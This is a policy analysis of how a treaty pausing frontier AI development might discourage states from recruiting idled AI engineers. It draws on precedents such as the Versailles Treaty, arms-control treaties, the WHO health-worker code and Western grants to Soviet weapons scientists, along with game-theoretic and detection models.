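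The Gulf states would probably make the largest new bids if both the United States and China paused. They can offer high untaxed salaries, and the UAE has already used a small foreign team to build a large model, Falcon. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, import advanced AI chips without a license (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The US Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the strikes on Iran.

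That makes the UAE less vulnerable to a refused license than it was in 2025, but the United States could restore the requirement. The region also depends heavily on one supplier, as Hancock notes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026). Saudi teams cannot always use the chips on Saudi soil. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia capacity by 84 megawatts, of which 50 were for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That left 34 megawatts for everyone else, including Humain's own researchers.

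Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have less reason to risk angering the United States by hiring for prohibited work. They would more likely want engineers to work in universities and medical companies or to inspect AI models. Britain already has a government body that does such inspections, the AI Security Institute. Epoch AI describes Germany, Japan and France as marginal in large AI clusters, despite their strength in older kinds of supercomputing. France might bargain harder than the others before joining a pause, because it has tried to build AI companies that do not depend on the United States.

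South Korea could become a stronger bidder. Its companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and KAIST rose from fifteenth in 2022 to third in 2025 among institutions in the Carnegie Endowment study of AI researchers. Announced data centers could also change the chip ratings. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for very large sites totaling 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Developers may not build all of these, and a pause would give investors a reason to cancel some.

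It is hard to predict whether India and Israel would bid. Both stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite pressure to join, but this is weak evidence that they would stay outside an AI treaty, which would impose different burdens. India could appeal to its many citizens in American AI companies, but it currently has few chips to offer them. Israel has a large pool of AI specialists for its size and would need fewer recruits.

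Russia has the clearest motive for secrecy but the least to offer engineers. Many of its own programmers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and sanctions restrict its access to Nvidia chips. An engineer with other choices would have little reason to go there, so Russia might have more success with theft than with recruitment.

### If the United States or China stayed out

If both countries joined, a state outside the pause would struggle to get more chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading chips, and the draft treaty provides for export controls and sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two countries could attract nearly every other state. But they estimate that if nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A state could shorten that time by recruiting an experienced team,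 so it would matter if even a few dozen engineers moved.

A pause that China refused to join would release far more engineers. The published contributor lists used by Scher and colleagues contain 2,164 names at Google, Meta and OpenAI and 544 at three Chinese developers. If only the American companies stopped, China could offer their engineers the same work, with chips, experienced colleagues and no local law against it. The United States would have a strong motive to keep its engineers, especially those who grew up in China.

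A pause by the United States alone would probably be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An engineer who expected American training to restart soon afterwards might simply wait.

If China paused and the United States did not, most frontier engineers would keep their jobs. American companies could hire the idled Chinese engineers at salaries few governments would match, and the US government would need to do little more than issue visas. China would then have a stronger motive than the United States to keep engineers from working for rivals, and might pay its engineers to stay or stop them from traveling. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might follow the United States in not pausing, because their chips and many of their partners are American.

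### When AI systems do the research

Recruits may be worth less than these comparisons suggest, because AI systems now do much of the work of AI research and a recruit has to leave the company's internal models behind. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. A state that could steal such a model could run thousands of instances of it at once, and might not bother to recruit.

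Know-how could still be valuable to a state that lacks the best models. Suppose a new institute with 1,000 chips wastes 60 percent of its chip time on uninformative experiments, and an experienced recruit could cut that to 30 percent. The institute would get 700 chips' worth of useful work instead of 400. To match that without the recruit, it would need 750 more chips, which would cost about $23 million at the price Scher and colleagues give.

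These percentages are invented, and a good model might give much of the same advice as the recruit. The institute could download an open Chinese model to write code and propose experiments. But the recruit may know which published methods failed inside a leading company, or how the company organized its AI systems to do research. An open model would not have learned this if the company kept it secret.

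Automation would also make chips more important, because a state would need them to run automated researchers as well as to test their ideas. Scher notes that experts disagree about how much a chip shortage limits AI research. If the limit is severe, a state with few chips would gain little from engineers or copied models. The UAE, which has chips but not the best models, would have more use for a recruit than India, which currently has few chips, or the United States, which already has the models.

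The terms of a pause could make human engineers more valuable again. The measures Scher considers include attempts to prevent the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research. If those attempts succeeded, people would be the main source of frontier know-how that a foreign state could still obtain.

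## How past treaties and codes have dealt with recruitment

Governments have tried before to keep certain experts from working for other countries. In 1919 the victors of the First World War promised not to employ German military instructors. The main nuclear and chemical weapons treaties forbid states to help others make those weapons. Health ministries have agreed to a voluntary code on recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. In the 1990s the United States, the European Union and Japan paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research at home.

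### Article 179 of the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, of whom at most 4,000 could be officers, and abolished the air force. Tens of thousands of experienced officers lost their posts, and other armies could use them.

Article 179, which the US State Department's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)* reprints with notes, put duties on both Germany and the Allied powers. Germany had to take "appropriate measures to prevent German nationals from leaving her territory" to join or train a foreign army, navy or air service. In return, the Allied powers promised not to enroll Germans in their forces to help with military training, or to employ them as military instructors. France kept the right to recruit Germans for its Foreign Legion. The Allied promise is an early no-recruitment clause, a treaty term in which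 states agree not to recruit certain experts, either at all or for certain work.

Other articles made it harder for Germany to pass people quickly through its small army to build up a reserve. New officers had to serve for 25 consecutive years, and no more than 5 percent of the officer corps, or 200 people, could leave early in any year.

Article 179 covered instructors but not designers. France could not hire a German pilot to teach at an air force school, but a French company could hire a German engineer to design an engine. The treaty also banned Germany from having submarines, so in 1922 three German shipyards set up a design office in the Netherlands, which designed submarines for Finland, Turkey, Spain and other customers. This work kept the designers in practice for thirteen years without breaching Article 179, and when Germany started building submarines again in 1935, its first models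 drew on it.

The State Department's editors note that German officers also "frequently found employment abroad" in military missions, and that after 1933 these included officers connected with the active forces. They list missions in China, Argentina, Colombia and El Salvador. None of the four countries was a party to the treaty, so they broke no promise by hiring the officers, although Germany broke its promise by letting them go. China's advisers included Hans von Seeckt, who had commanded the German army until 1926. At least one party to the treaty, Bolivia, also hired a German instructor at the end of the 1920s, Ernst Röhm, who later headed the Nazi storm troopers.

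The most serious evasion took place in the Soviet Union, which was not a party to the treaty either. From the mid-1920s the German army secretly ran a flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, where it trained more than 100 fighter pilots. It later also secretly ran a tank school near Kazan and a site for testing poison gas. Soviet officers trained alongside Germans at the tank school, which was the kind of help that Article 179 prohibited. The German army formally discharged the officers it sent, and they traveled as civilians.

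An Allied commission monitored the treaty's military terms inside Germany. The German army violated those terms from the outset by hiding weapons and supporting an illegal paramilitary force, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919). The commission had no access to Soviet territory and left Germany in January 1927. The Manchester Guardian had exposed part of the Soviet arrangement a month earlier, but the schools stayed open until German-Soviet relations broke down in 1933.

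The article therefore failed mainly because the German government wanted it to fail and the most willing employers had never agreed to it. The record offers less evidence on whether such a promise works among states that want to keep it. Britain and France don't seem to have hired German instructors in large numbers, but they had little need for them.

### Bans on helping a weapons program

Later arms treaties ban help with the weapons they cover but do not mention recruitment, so whether hiring an expert counts as help depends on each treaty's wording.

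Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but Article I forbids them to "assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire them. All other parties promise in Article II not to make nuclear weapons and not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them. A non-nuclear party that hires a foreign bomb designer to build a weapon therefore breaches the treaty.

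The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every party the same duties. No party may develop chemical weapons or "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do anything the convention prohibits parties from doing. The word "anyone" covers companies, private individuals and states outside the convention. The convention also requires each party to make the prohibited activities a crime for its own citizens, even when they are abroad.

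The differences matter in practice:

| Situation | Nuclear treaty | Chemical convention |
|---|---|---|
| A party without nuclear weapons hires a foreigner to help build the banned weapon | Breach | Breach |
| One of the five nuclear powers hires a foreigner to improve its own weapons of this type | No breach | Breach |
| A party without nuclear weapons sends an expert to help another such state build the weapon | Breach by the receiving state if it is a party; the text does not clearly bar the sender | Breach by the sender, and by the receiving state if it is a party |
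| A party hires a former weapons expert for civilian work | No breach | No breach |
| An expert goes abroad unprompted to work on the weapon | No explicit duty to punish the expert | The home state must treat it as a crime |

Some governments have filled the gaps in the nuclear treaty with national laws. Americans, for example, need authorization from the Energy Department before they help with many foreign nuclear projects, including civilian ones. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw help for terrorists and other private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its main prohibition does not cover an engineer who joins a foreign government's program.

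Iraq's case shows that a ban on receiving assistance does little if nobody can detect the assistance. In the late 1980s Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, secretly obtained help from several German specialists in centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout this period but learned the size of the secret program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. A German court convicted one of the specialists, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999.

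Civilian work can also provide cover for weapons work. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a high-explosive detonation system of a kind that could be used in a nuclear bomb. The expert had spent much of a career in another country's nuclear weapons program and was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. The expert's official job was to help Iran make tiny industrial diamonds, a process that also uses carefully controlled explosions. The contract could have been lawful even if part of the work was not.

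Inspectors under both treaties mainly check materials and facilities. The nuclear agency accounts for uranium and plutonium, and the chemical weapons agency checks declared stocks and plants. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff at a site they visit, so they could question a foreign chemist there. But neither treaty requires a government to list the foreign experts it employs.

### The World Health Organization's code

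Poor countries' complaints about losing doctors and nurses led to the only global agreement on recruitment in a whole profession. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it as a code of practice in May 2010, after six years of consultation. The code is meant to address the shortages that health workers leave behind, whereas an arms treaty is concerned with the work that recruits do in their new country.

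The WHO code on recruiting health workers (WHO, 2010) is voluntary. Its central rule is that states "should discourage active recruitment" from developing countries with critical shortages of health workers. Employers should also avoid recruiting people who still owe service to their own health system, such as a doctor with an unexpired public contract. Under Article 3.4, nothing in the code limits health workers' freedom to move to a country that wishes to admit and employ them.

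A British hospital that sends a recruiter to Lagos acts against the code, but a Nigerian nurse who finds the same job online and applies does not. The code does not define active recruitment, so cases in between, such as a social media advert that Nigerian nurses are likely to see, are open to argument. The expert group that reviewed the code in 2024 was still asking WHO for a clear working definition, according to WHO's *Health and care workforce* (2025).

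States are supposed to report to WHO every three years on their laws, their migration data and the steps they have taken. Participation has grown slowly, from 56 countries in the first round to 86 in the fifth as of September 2024, including eight of the ten main destination countries. Of the 55 countries that WHO then listed as most vulnerable, only 16 reported. By comparison, about 18 years after adoption, 99 percent of states were reporting under WHO's binding rules on disease outbreaks and 74 percent under its tobacco treaty.

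The reports show that the route the code restricts may be a minor one. Of the 73 states that described their routes, 84 percent reported direct applications for jobs or courses, the most common way in. States also reported 94 bilateral agreements on health workers' migration, but fewer than 40 had data on how many people moved.

### Britain's list and the effect on migration

Britain has gone further than the code requires. In 2001, England told public hospitals not to recruit actively from poor countries unless the two governments had agreed to it. Current British rules bar employers and agencies from actively recruiting from more than 50 countries on a "red list", which is based on WHO's list, though people from those countries may still apply directly. Countries on an "amber list" allow recruitment under an agreement with Britain. Health service employers may use only agencies that follow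 the rules, so an agency that breaks them can lose business.

In 2009, James Buchan and colleagues used professional registers and work permits to study the English rules. The inflow of nurses had fallen considerably since 2002 and that of doctors since 2004, and people in Ghana and Kenya thought British recruiters had become much less active. But Britain also had fewer vacancies and had made entry harder, so the researchers could not determine how much of the fall was due to the rules. Inflows rose again when demand rose. In the year to March 2022, about 3,000 nurses and midwives trained in Nigeria joined the British register, although Nigeria was on the red list. The register does not record whether a recruiter had approached them.

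Figures from the United States, which relied on the WHO code without a comparable list, also show no fall. Akhenaten Tankwanchi and two colleagues counted 7,830 doctors of sub-Saharan African origin in the American workforce in 2002, 9,938 in 2010 and 11,787 in 2013. The average increase was about 260 a year before the code and about 620 a year after it. Some of the later arrivals must have left Africa before 2010, because foreign doctors must train in an American hospital before practicing independently. A growing number had also attended medical school outside the region. The code may therefore have had some effect, but not enough to reverse the trend.

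Worldwide totals fit this pattern. WHO reports that between 2018 and 2021 the number of foreign-trained doctors and nurses rose by 2 to 57 percent in a group of rich countries, though their share of the workforce stayed stable. About 72,000 doctors and 164,000 nurses from the 55 vulnerable countries were working in 79 destination countries. Nobody knows what the totals would have been without the code.

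WHO's expert group judged the code's effectiveness by its influence on policies and actions, not by whether fewer people moved. It found better data, more awareness and some adoption in national policy. Its final report was more critical about money, stating that investments in poorer countries' health systems "have not materialised". Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* quotes this passage and presents it as a verdict that the code is not working, though the passage concerns compensation for poor countries rather than recruitment itself.

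In 2025 several countries asked for enforcement clauses in the WHO code on international recruitment of health workers, according to Health Policy Watch's *Countries Call for Enforcement of Code on International Recruitment of Health Workers*. Member states amended the code for the first time in May 2026, but it is still voluntary and has no enforcement clauses. According to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update 23 May 2026* (2026), the amendments extend the code to health workers who take jobs as care workers, confirm that it applies in emergencies and encourage rich countries to invest in the places they recruit from. The United States, one of the largest destinations for doctors and nurses, did not attend the assembly. The World Health Professions Alliance, which represents 47 million health workers, warned in its *WHPA statement, led by FIP* (2026) that the changes would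 not be enough to stem active recruitment.

A list can also harm people it was supposed to protect. The Center for Global Development's *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted* argues that many governments misread WHO's list as a ban on all recruitment from the 55 countries, when WHO allows recruitment under agreements that help the source country. It reports that some trained nurses in Ghana cannot find enough work at home but struggle to move because foreign employers are wary of hiring them.

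### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile institutes, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Many suffered large pay cuts or lost their government work. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them, so they offered the scientists civilian work at home.

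The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in November 1992, but a dispute between Russia's president and parliament delayed it, and the first projects were approved only in March 1994. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote in a memoir that he had offered to work for the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992, two years before those approvals, because he was desperate for a job.

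Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, describe how the center chose its projects. A team at a Russian institute proposed several months or years of civilian research and named the people who would do it. The Russian government had to approve the proposal before the center sent it to the funding countries, whose experts checked the science, the number of weapons scientists on the team and whether the results could have military uses. American officials rejected one proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites, because the same technology could launch several warheads. Once the board agreed to a project, the center paid the scientists tax-free and directly into their own bank accounts, so their institutes could not take a share.

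In 2001 a senior scientist typically got $20 to $22 for each day of work. The average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine, where a sister center operated. The sums were small for the donors:

| Source of project money, both centers, 1994 to March 2001 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| United States | 159.3 |
| European Union | 104.6 |
| Japan | 37.1 |
| Canada and other countries | 18.2 |
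| Private companies | 9.3 |
| Total | 328.5 |

By 1998 the Moscow center had involved 21,000 scientists and engineers in its work. By the end of 2017 more than 76,000 had received grants totaling $569.4 million, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. That averages about $7,500 each over 23 years, or about 357 days' work at $21 a day.

Most recipients worked on the grants only part-time. In 2000, about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9 and 22 percent of the original total, worked on American-funded projects at the two centers. Three-quarters of them did so for four and a half months or less. GAO found that the project agreements did not let auditors track what scientists did the rest of the time, so a scientist could work on a funded project for part of the year and advise a foreign weapons program for the rest. Four biological institutes under Russia's defense ministry never submitted proposals,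 so the grants did not reach their scientists.

### Whether the grants changed scientists' plans

The best evidence on the scientists' intentions comes from Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, who surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a lecture Ball gave on the results in 2004. Of the scientists surveyed, 21 percent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. Among those who had received a Western grant, 12 percent were willing to go, compared with 25 percent of those who had not.

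If the figures are taken at face value, a grant program that reached 1,000 such scientists would reduce the number open to an offer from 250 to 120. But scientists who won Western grants may already have been more attached to the West or had better prospects. Ball and Gerber's results partly address this objection. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones, so the ability to win a grant does not fully explain the difference. A comparison with the 12 percent of respondents who had applied for Western grants and failed would be more informative, but Ball's summary groups them with those who never applied.

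The survey has other limits. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out many of the nuclear weapons designers who worried Western governments most. A State Department program that supported the ISTC paid for the survey and had an interest in a favorable result. Scientists who said they would consider a job in North Korea would not necessarily have taken one. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) judged Western aid a success overall but warned that one scientist in five was still willing to consider such a move.

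A different grant program allowed a better test of whether money keeps scientists in research. In the early 1990s the financier George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists who qualified under a formula based on their publications. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff. The grants more than doubled publications and made scientists significantly more likely to stay in science. Even small sums evidently mattered when other funding had disappeared. But keeping scientists in research is different from keeping them out of foreign weapons programs, since someone who leaves research to open a shop does not help such a program.

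No one knows how many weapons scientists went to countries of concern. Alessi and Lehman believed the center had prevented a "hemorrhage", but they were hardly neutral, since Lehman later chaired its governing board. Foreign governments could also acquire know-how without hiring anyone away. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to training. In July 1998, for example, Russia closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

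Grant programs also tend to drift from the people they are for. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined a similar US Energy Department program and found that more than half of the about 6,450 people it had paid on 97 projects did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The program also paid 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were 21 at most when the Soviet Union collapsed. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them attract and keep young scientists and keep their facilities running. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) argued that the Moscow center's support for weapons institutes probably undid whatever good the center had done.

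The center also depended on Russia's consent, and Russia came to need it less. In 2007 a Russian atomic energy official told GAO that the Energy Department's program was no longer relevant, because Russia's economy was strong and its scientists no longer posed a risk. President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree in August 2010 to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. That year the center still paid more than 11,000 scientists, and about three-quarters of its ongoing projects were in Russia. It closed its Moscow office in 2015 and moved to Kazakhstan.

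A government can make the same kind of offer to one person. Wouter Basson had led South Africa's secret chemical and biological weapons program under apartheid. The United States and Britain pressed Nelson Mandela's government to act after Basson made several trips to Libya, and in 1995 the government rehired him as a military doctor.

### How the approaches compare

| Arrangement | Whom it bound | What outsiders could check | What weakened it |
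|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, Article 179 | Germany and the Allied powers | Military sites in Germany, until 1927 | Germany's own evasion; employers outside the treaty |
| Nuclear treaty | The five nuclear powers on giving help; other parties on receiving it | Nuclear material and facilities | Secret hiring; civilian jobs as cover |
| Chemical convention | All parties, which must also bind their citizens | Declared chemicals and plants; staff at inspected sites | No duty to declare foreign experts; lawful work that uses the same skills |
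| WHO code | Nobody legally | What states chose to report | Direct applications; vague terms; little compensation for poor countries |
| ISTC | Donors and host governments, by agreement | Work on funded projects | Part-time pay; institutes it could not reach; Russia's withdrawal |

The arrangements also differed in how they treated experts. Article 179 required Germany to keep people from leaving for certain jobs, which few democracies would now accept. The WHO code leaves individuals entirely free to leave, so it can do little about those who want to. The chemical convention falls between the two: a chemist may work abroad but commits a crime by making weapons there. Only the ISTC gave experts a reason to turn down a foreign offer, and it is the only arrangement for which anyone has asked experts whether they would turn one down.

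## Whether an AI treaty could discourage recruitment

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no article on recruitment, but Article VIII would make some hiring unlawful. It restricts two classes of research. States may allow "controlled" research if they monitor it, but must prevent "prohibited" research by anyone in their territory. The article also bans assisting prohibited research, which includes funding, hosting, supervising and teaching. Scher later used "restricted research" for the prohibited class alone, and the term has that meaning here.

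A state would therefore break the treaty by paying an engineer to find much cheaper ways of training general-purpose models, but not by paying the same engineer to speed up weather forecasts. Article IX allows inspectors to monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related areas, but it does not stop these people from changing jobs. A state could hire 200 idled engineers for lawful work and keep them ready for the end of the pause without breaking any rule.

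### Four possible clauses

A treaty could go further in four ways:

| Clause | What each state would promise |
|---|---|
| No active recruitment | Not to seek out and approach frontier AI engineers in other member states, though it could hire those who apply unprompted |
| No hiring for restricted research | Not to employ, pay or host anyone for restricted research, and to stop employers in its territory from doing so |
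| Notification | To report each hire of a former frontier engineer to the treaty's inspectors, with the employer, the kind of work and the chips available |
| Shared fund | To help pay idled engineers who do lawful work |

Four cases show where the wording would cause trouble:

| Case | No active recruitment | No hiring for restricted research | Notification | Shared fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General talent visa | Allowed unless officials approach the engineer | Visa allowed; the job may not be | Visa office may not know the employer | Must say whether payments continue abroad |
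| State-owned company | Unclear if it only advertises | Depends on the work | Company reports the hire | Company may offer more |
| Remote contractor | Breach if a state made the approach | Depends on the work | Must say which state reports | Engineer might draw both incomes |
| Citizen returning home | Allowed if unprompted | Depends on the work | New employer reports the hire | Must say whether payments continue abroad |

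Holders of Britain's Global Talent visa can change jobs without telling the Home Office, so the duty to report a hire would have to fall on employers.

A ban on active recruitment would have to specify whether it covers public job adverts, such as one posted by a state-owned company in Abu Dhabi that engineers in California can read. The World Health Organization's code on health workers does not make this clear. The ban would also have to specify which employers it covers. If it covered only ministries, a government could recruit through the companies it owns, but a ban on all employers would stop a company in London from contacting an engineer in Paris about a job in medical software. The ban could cover companies only when a government directs or pays for the recruitment, but outsiders can seldom tell when that happens.

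A contractor might live in California, bill an Abu Dhabi company through their own firm and use chips in a third country. Scher and colleagues listed many forms of assistance so that each state would be responsible for its part of such an arrangement. A notification clause would also have to cover service contracts as well as employment, and it could make the state where the paying company is registered responsible for the report.

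The last case is an engineer from Shanghai who loses a job in San Francisco and returns home to look for work. Nobody has recruited the engineer, even if the Chinese embassy has had their name on a list for years. A new job would be unlawful only if it involved restricted research.

The ban on hiring for restricted research is the easiest to apply, because it depends on the work and not on how the engineer came to be doing it. The draft nearly contains this ban already. It could add "employing" to its list of forbidden assistance and state that the rule applies whatever the worker's nationality, residence or type of contract. Unlike the ban, notification would reveal a team that a state was keeping in reserve. Finke recommends that a state leaving an AI treaty give four months' notice. A state with a team ready could start large training runs on the day the notice expired, so other members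 would want to know about the team much earlier.

### How US law defines a malign program

The CHIPS and Science Act shows how hard it is to define unacceptable recruitment. Its definition of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", as codified in the U.S. Code, has two tests. The arrangement must offer a benefit in exchange for at least one of nine things, such as transferring information without permission, recruiting other researchers or hiding the arrangement from an employer. The sponsor must also be a "foreign country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or any other country the Secretary of State names), an entity based in one, or an institution or program on a government list.

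The benefit can be almost anything, including a free trip, an honorary title or a chance of promotion. The University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* explains that the White House science office's February 2024 guidelines use similar wording for the wider category of foreign talent recruitment programs. A definition that broad needs exceptions, and the list that Oklahoma State University gives its staff includes sabbaticals, visiting posts and awards such as the Nobel Prize. It ends with any other international activity that the head of the funding agency considers appropriate. A treaty would have no agency head to settle doubtful cases, so governments that distrusted one another would have to agree on who would settle them.

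The definition would also work badly for a pause. Suppose an engineer leaves a San Francisco company and moves to Shenzhen to train a model above the treaty's limit, under an open contract that either side can end. Unless the engineer brings an employer's secrets, none of the nine conditions clearly applies. But a professor who spends two months a year on medical imaging in Beijing would be in a malign program if the contract required them to recruit one student. Congress was worried about researchers with divided loyalties, and four of the nine conditions apply only to people with US government research awards, which most company engineers don't have.

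A treaty also could not copy the American list of countries of concern. China would not sign an agreement that named it, and a clause that named no countries would apply to American recruitment too. An identical contract from an institute in Abu Dhabi would normally pass the American test, because the UAE is not on the list.

### The argument for a clause

The case for restricting recruitment has five premises, and some are much stronger than others:

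1. *A pause would idle engineers who could help a state break it or restart quickly.* This is likely while people still supply judgement that AI systems lack, but it becomes less true as AI does more of the research.
2. *Some states would hire them for that purpose.* China's secret recruitment of former ASML engineers shows that states do such things. Nobody knows how many would do so during a pause.
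3. *A ban on the research would not be enough.* If inspectors could find every forbidden experiment, they would have little reason to care who employed whom. They probably can't, because small groups of chips are easy to hide. A state that hires twenty specialists in large training runs gives a warning that its chips may not.
4. *States would keep the promise, or others would catch them if they didn't.* This depends on what a state gains by cheating and on how visible a hire is.
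5. *The benefits would outweigh the harm to engineers and to lawful research.* This is plausible for a ban on hiring for restricted research, and doubtful for a general ban on approaching people.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, are each deciding whether to bid for idled engineers. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B abstains | B bids |
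|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A bids | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B abstains, A gets 4 by bidding and 3 by abstaining. If B bids, A gets 2 by bidding and 1 by abstaining. A therefore gets one more point by bidding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both bid and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both abstained.

A treaty can change this by penalizing bids. A state gains 1 by bidding, so it will abstain if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 1. The penalty must exceed 2 if inspectors detect half of all bids, and 10 if they detect a tenth.

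Inspectors' mistakes make deterrence harder, and they are likely because lawful and unlawful hires can look alike. If inspectors detect half of all bids but also wrongly accuse a fifth of the states that abstain, bidding adds only 0.3 to a state's chance of punishment (0.5 − 0.2). With a penalty of 3, the expected loss from bidding is then 0.9, which is no longer enough to deter it.

Under the draft, penalties for a violation could include closer monitoring, the loss of AI hardware and sanctions. Finke is more pessimistic, assuming that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Hiring ten engineers might not damage a state's reputation much if it could plausibly describe them as weather forecasters.

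The other state could also retaliate by bidding. The cheat would then get 2 instead of 4, a penalty of 2, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a pause between two countries whose payoffs rank in the same order. In its example, a detection rate of about 32 percent is enough, because successful cheating gains a country only 0.7 and being caught lowers its payoff by 2.2 (0.7 ÷ 2.2 = 0.32). Both sets of values are illustrative, so neither percentage is a forecast.

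The threat of retaliation deters a state only if it expects its rival to abstain otherwise. If A is sure that B will bid anyway, A loses nothing by provoking B. Gan likewise finds that a race between the two countries remains possible even with monitoring. Retaliation must also come in time. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years later, because its computing power keeps growing. A recruited team could shorten that time further. A state that discovered its rival had hired the forty best engineers could not easily get them back.

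Real states are also less alike than A and B. The United States employs most of the engineers and would gain from a general ban on bidding, while the UAE would give up one of its few ways to attract them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar imbalance in AI capability. It finds that even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might gain by joining a treaty, and that if it would not, the state behind could offer it concessions. With recruitment, the United States would probably have to make the concessions instead. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

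### Adding a state outside the treaty

Now suppose a third state stays outside the treaty and hires the engineers whom A and B leave alone. This costs A and B some amount, *x*, each if both abstain. For simplicity, assume that it costs them half as much if only one abstains and nothing if both bid, because they then outbid the outsider:

| Loss to the outsider (*x*) | Payoff if both abstain | Payoff if both bid | Gain from bidding |
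|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

A small loss makes the agreement harder to enforce, because the probability of detection times the penalty must now exceed 1.3. If the loss is greater than 1, A and B do better by bidding against each other than by abstaining, and no penalty could make the clause worthwhile.

That loss would be larger if the clause banned all recruitment than if it banned only hiring for restricted research. Under the broader ban, A could not make a counteroffer to an engineer in B whom the outsider had approached, but under the narrower one it could offer the engineer lawful work.

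The draft would put pressure on a state outside the treaty mainly through chips. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the proposal suggests that they could also stop it from renting chips or using their AI models. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans on a state if they had credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence or about to. Hiring engineers would seldom be enough evidence by itself. Members could also make it a crime for their citizens to do restricted research abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for chemical weapons, but this would deter only people who wanted to come home or had property there.

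### Detecting a forbidden hire

Inspectors could find openly hired engineers in tax, payroll and visa records, and could then ask what they were working on. A government that wanted to hide an engineer could keep them out of those records or give them a false name, as China reportedly did with the ASML veterans.

Interviews would help inspectors learn about recruitment from engineers who turned down offers. The draft would let the United States and China interview researchers, and would allow the researcher's home state to watch. An engineer who has joined a secret project will probably lie, but one who turned down an offer has little reason to. If a state approaches ten people for each one it hires, nine people per hire could tell inspectors about the offer.

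Scher suggests using financial intelligence to look for signs of hiring and of chip rentals. This should work best for detecting a contractor in California who receives regular payments from abroad. It would be least useful for detecting an engineer who has returned to their home country and is paid by an employer there.

Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects, in Scher's judgement. The draft would cancel any contract term that stopped an employee from reporting a violation. The US financial program on which Scher models rewards for whistleblowers has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If each person who knows about a project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so rises quickly with their number:

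| People who know | Chance of a report within a year | Penalty needed in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 17 |
| 14 | 25% | 4.1 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.6 |

The 2 percent figure is invented, and a frightened team would be less likely to talk. But the table shows why automation matters. Scher expects that once AI systems can do most AI research, a secret project will need little more than chips. Three people could then do work that once took fifty, so very few people would be able to report it.

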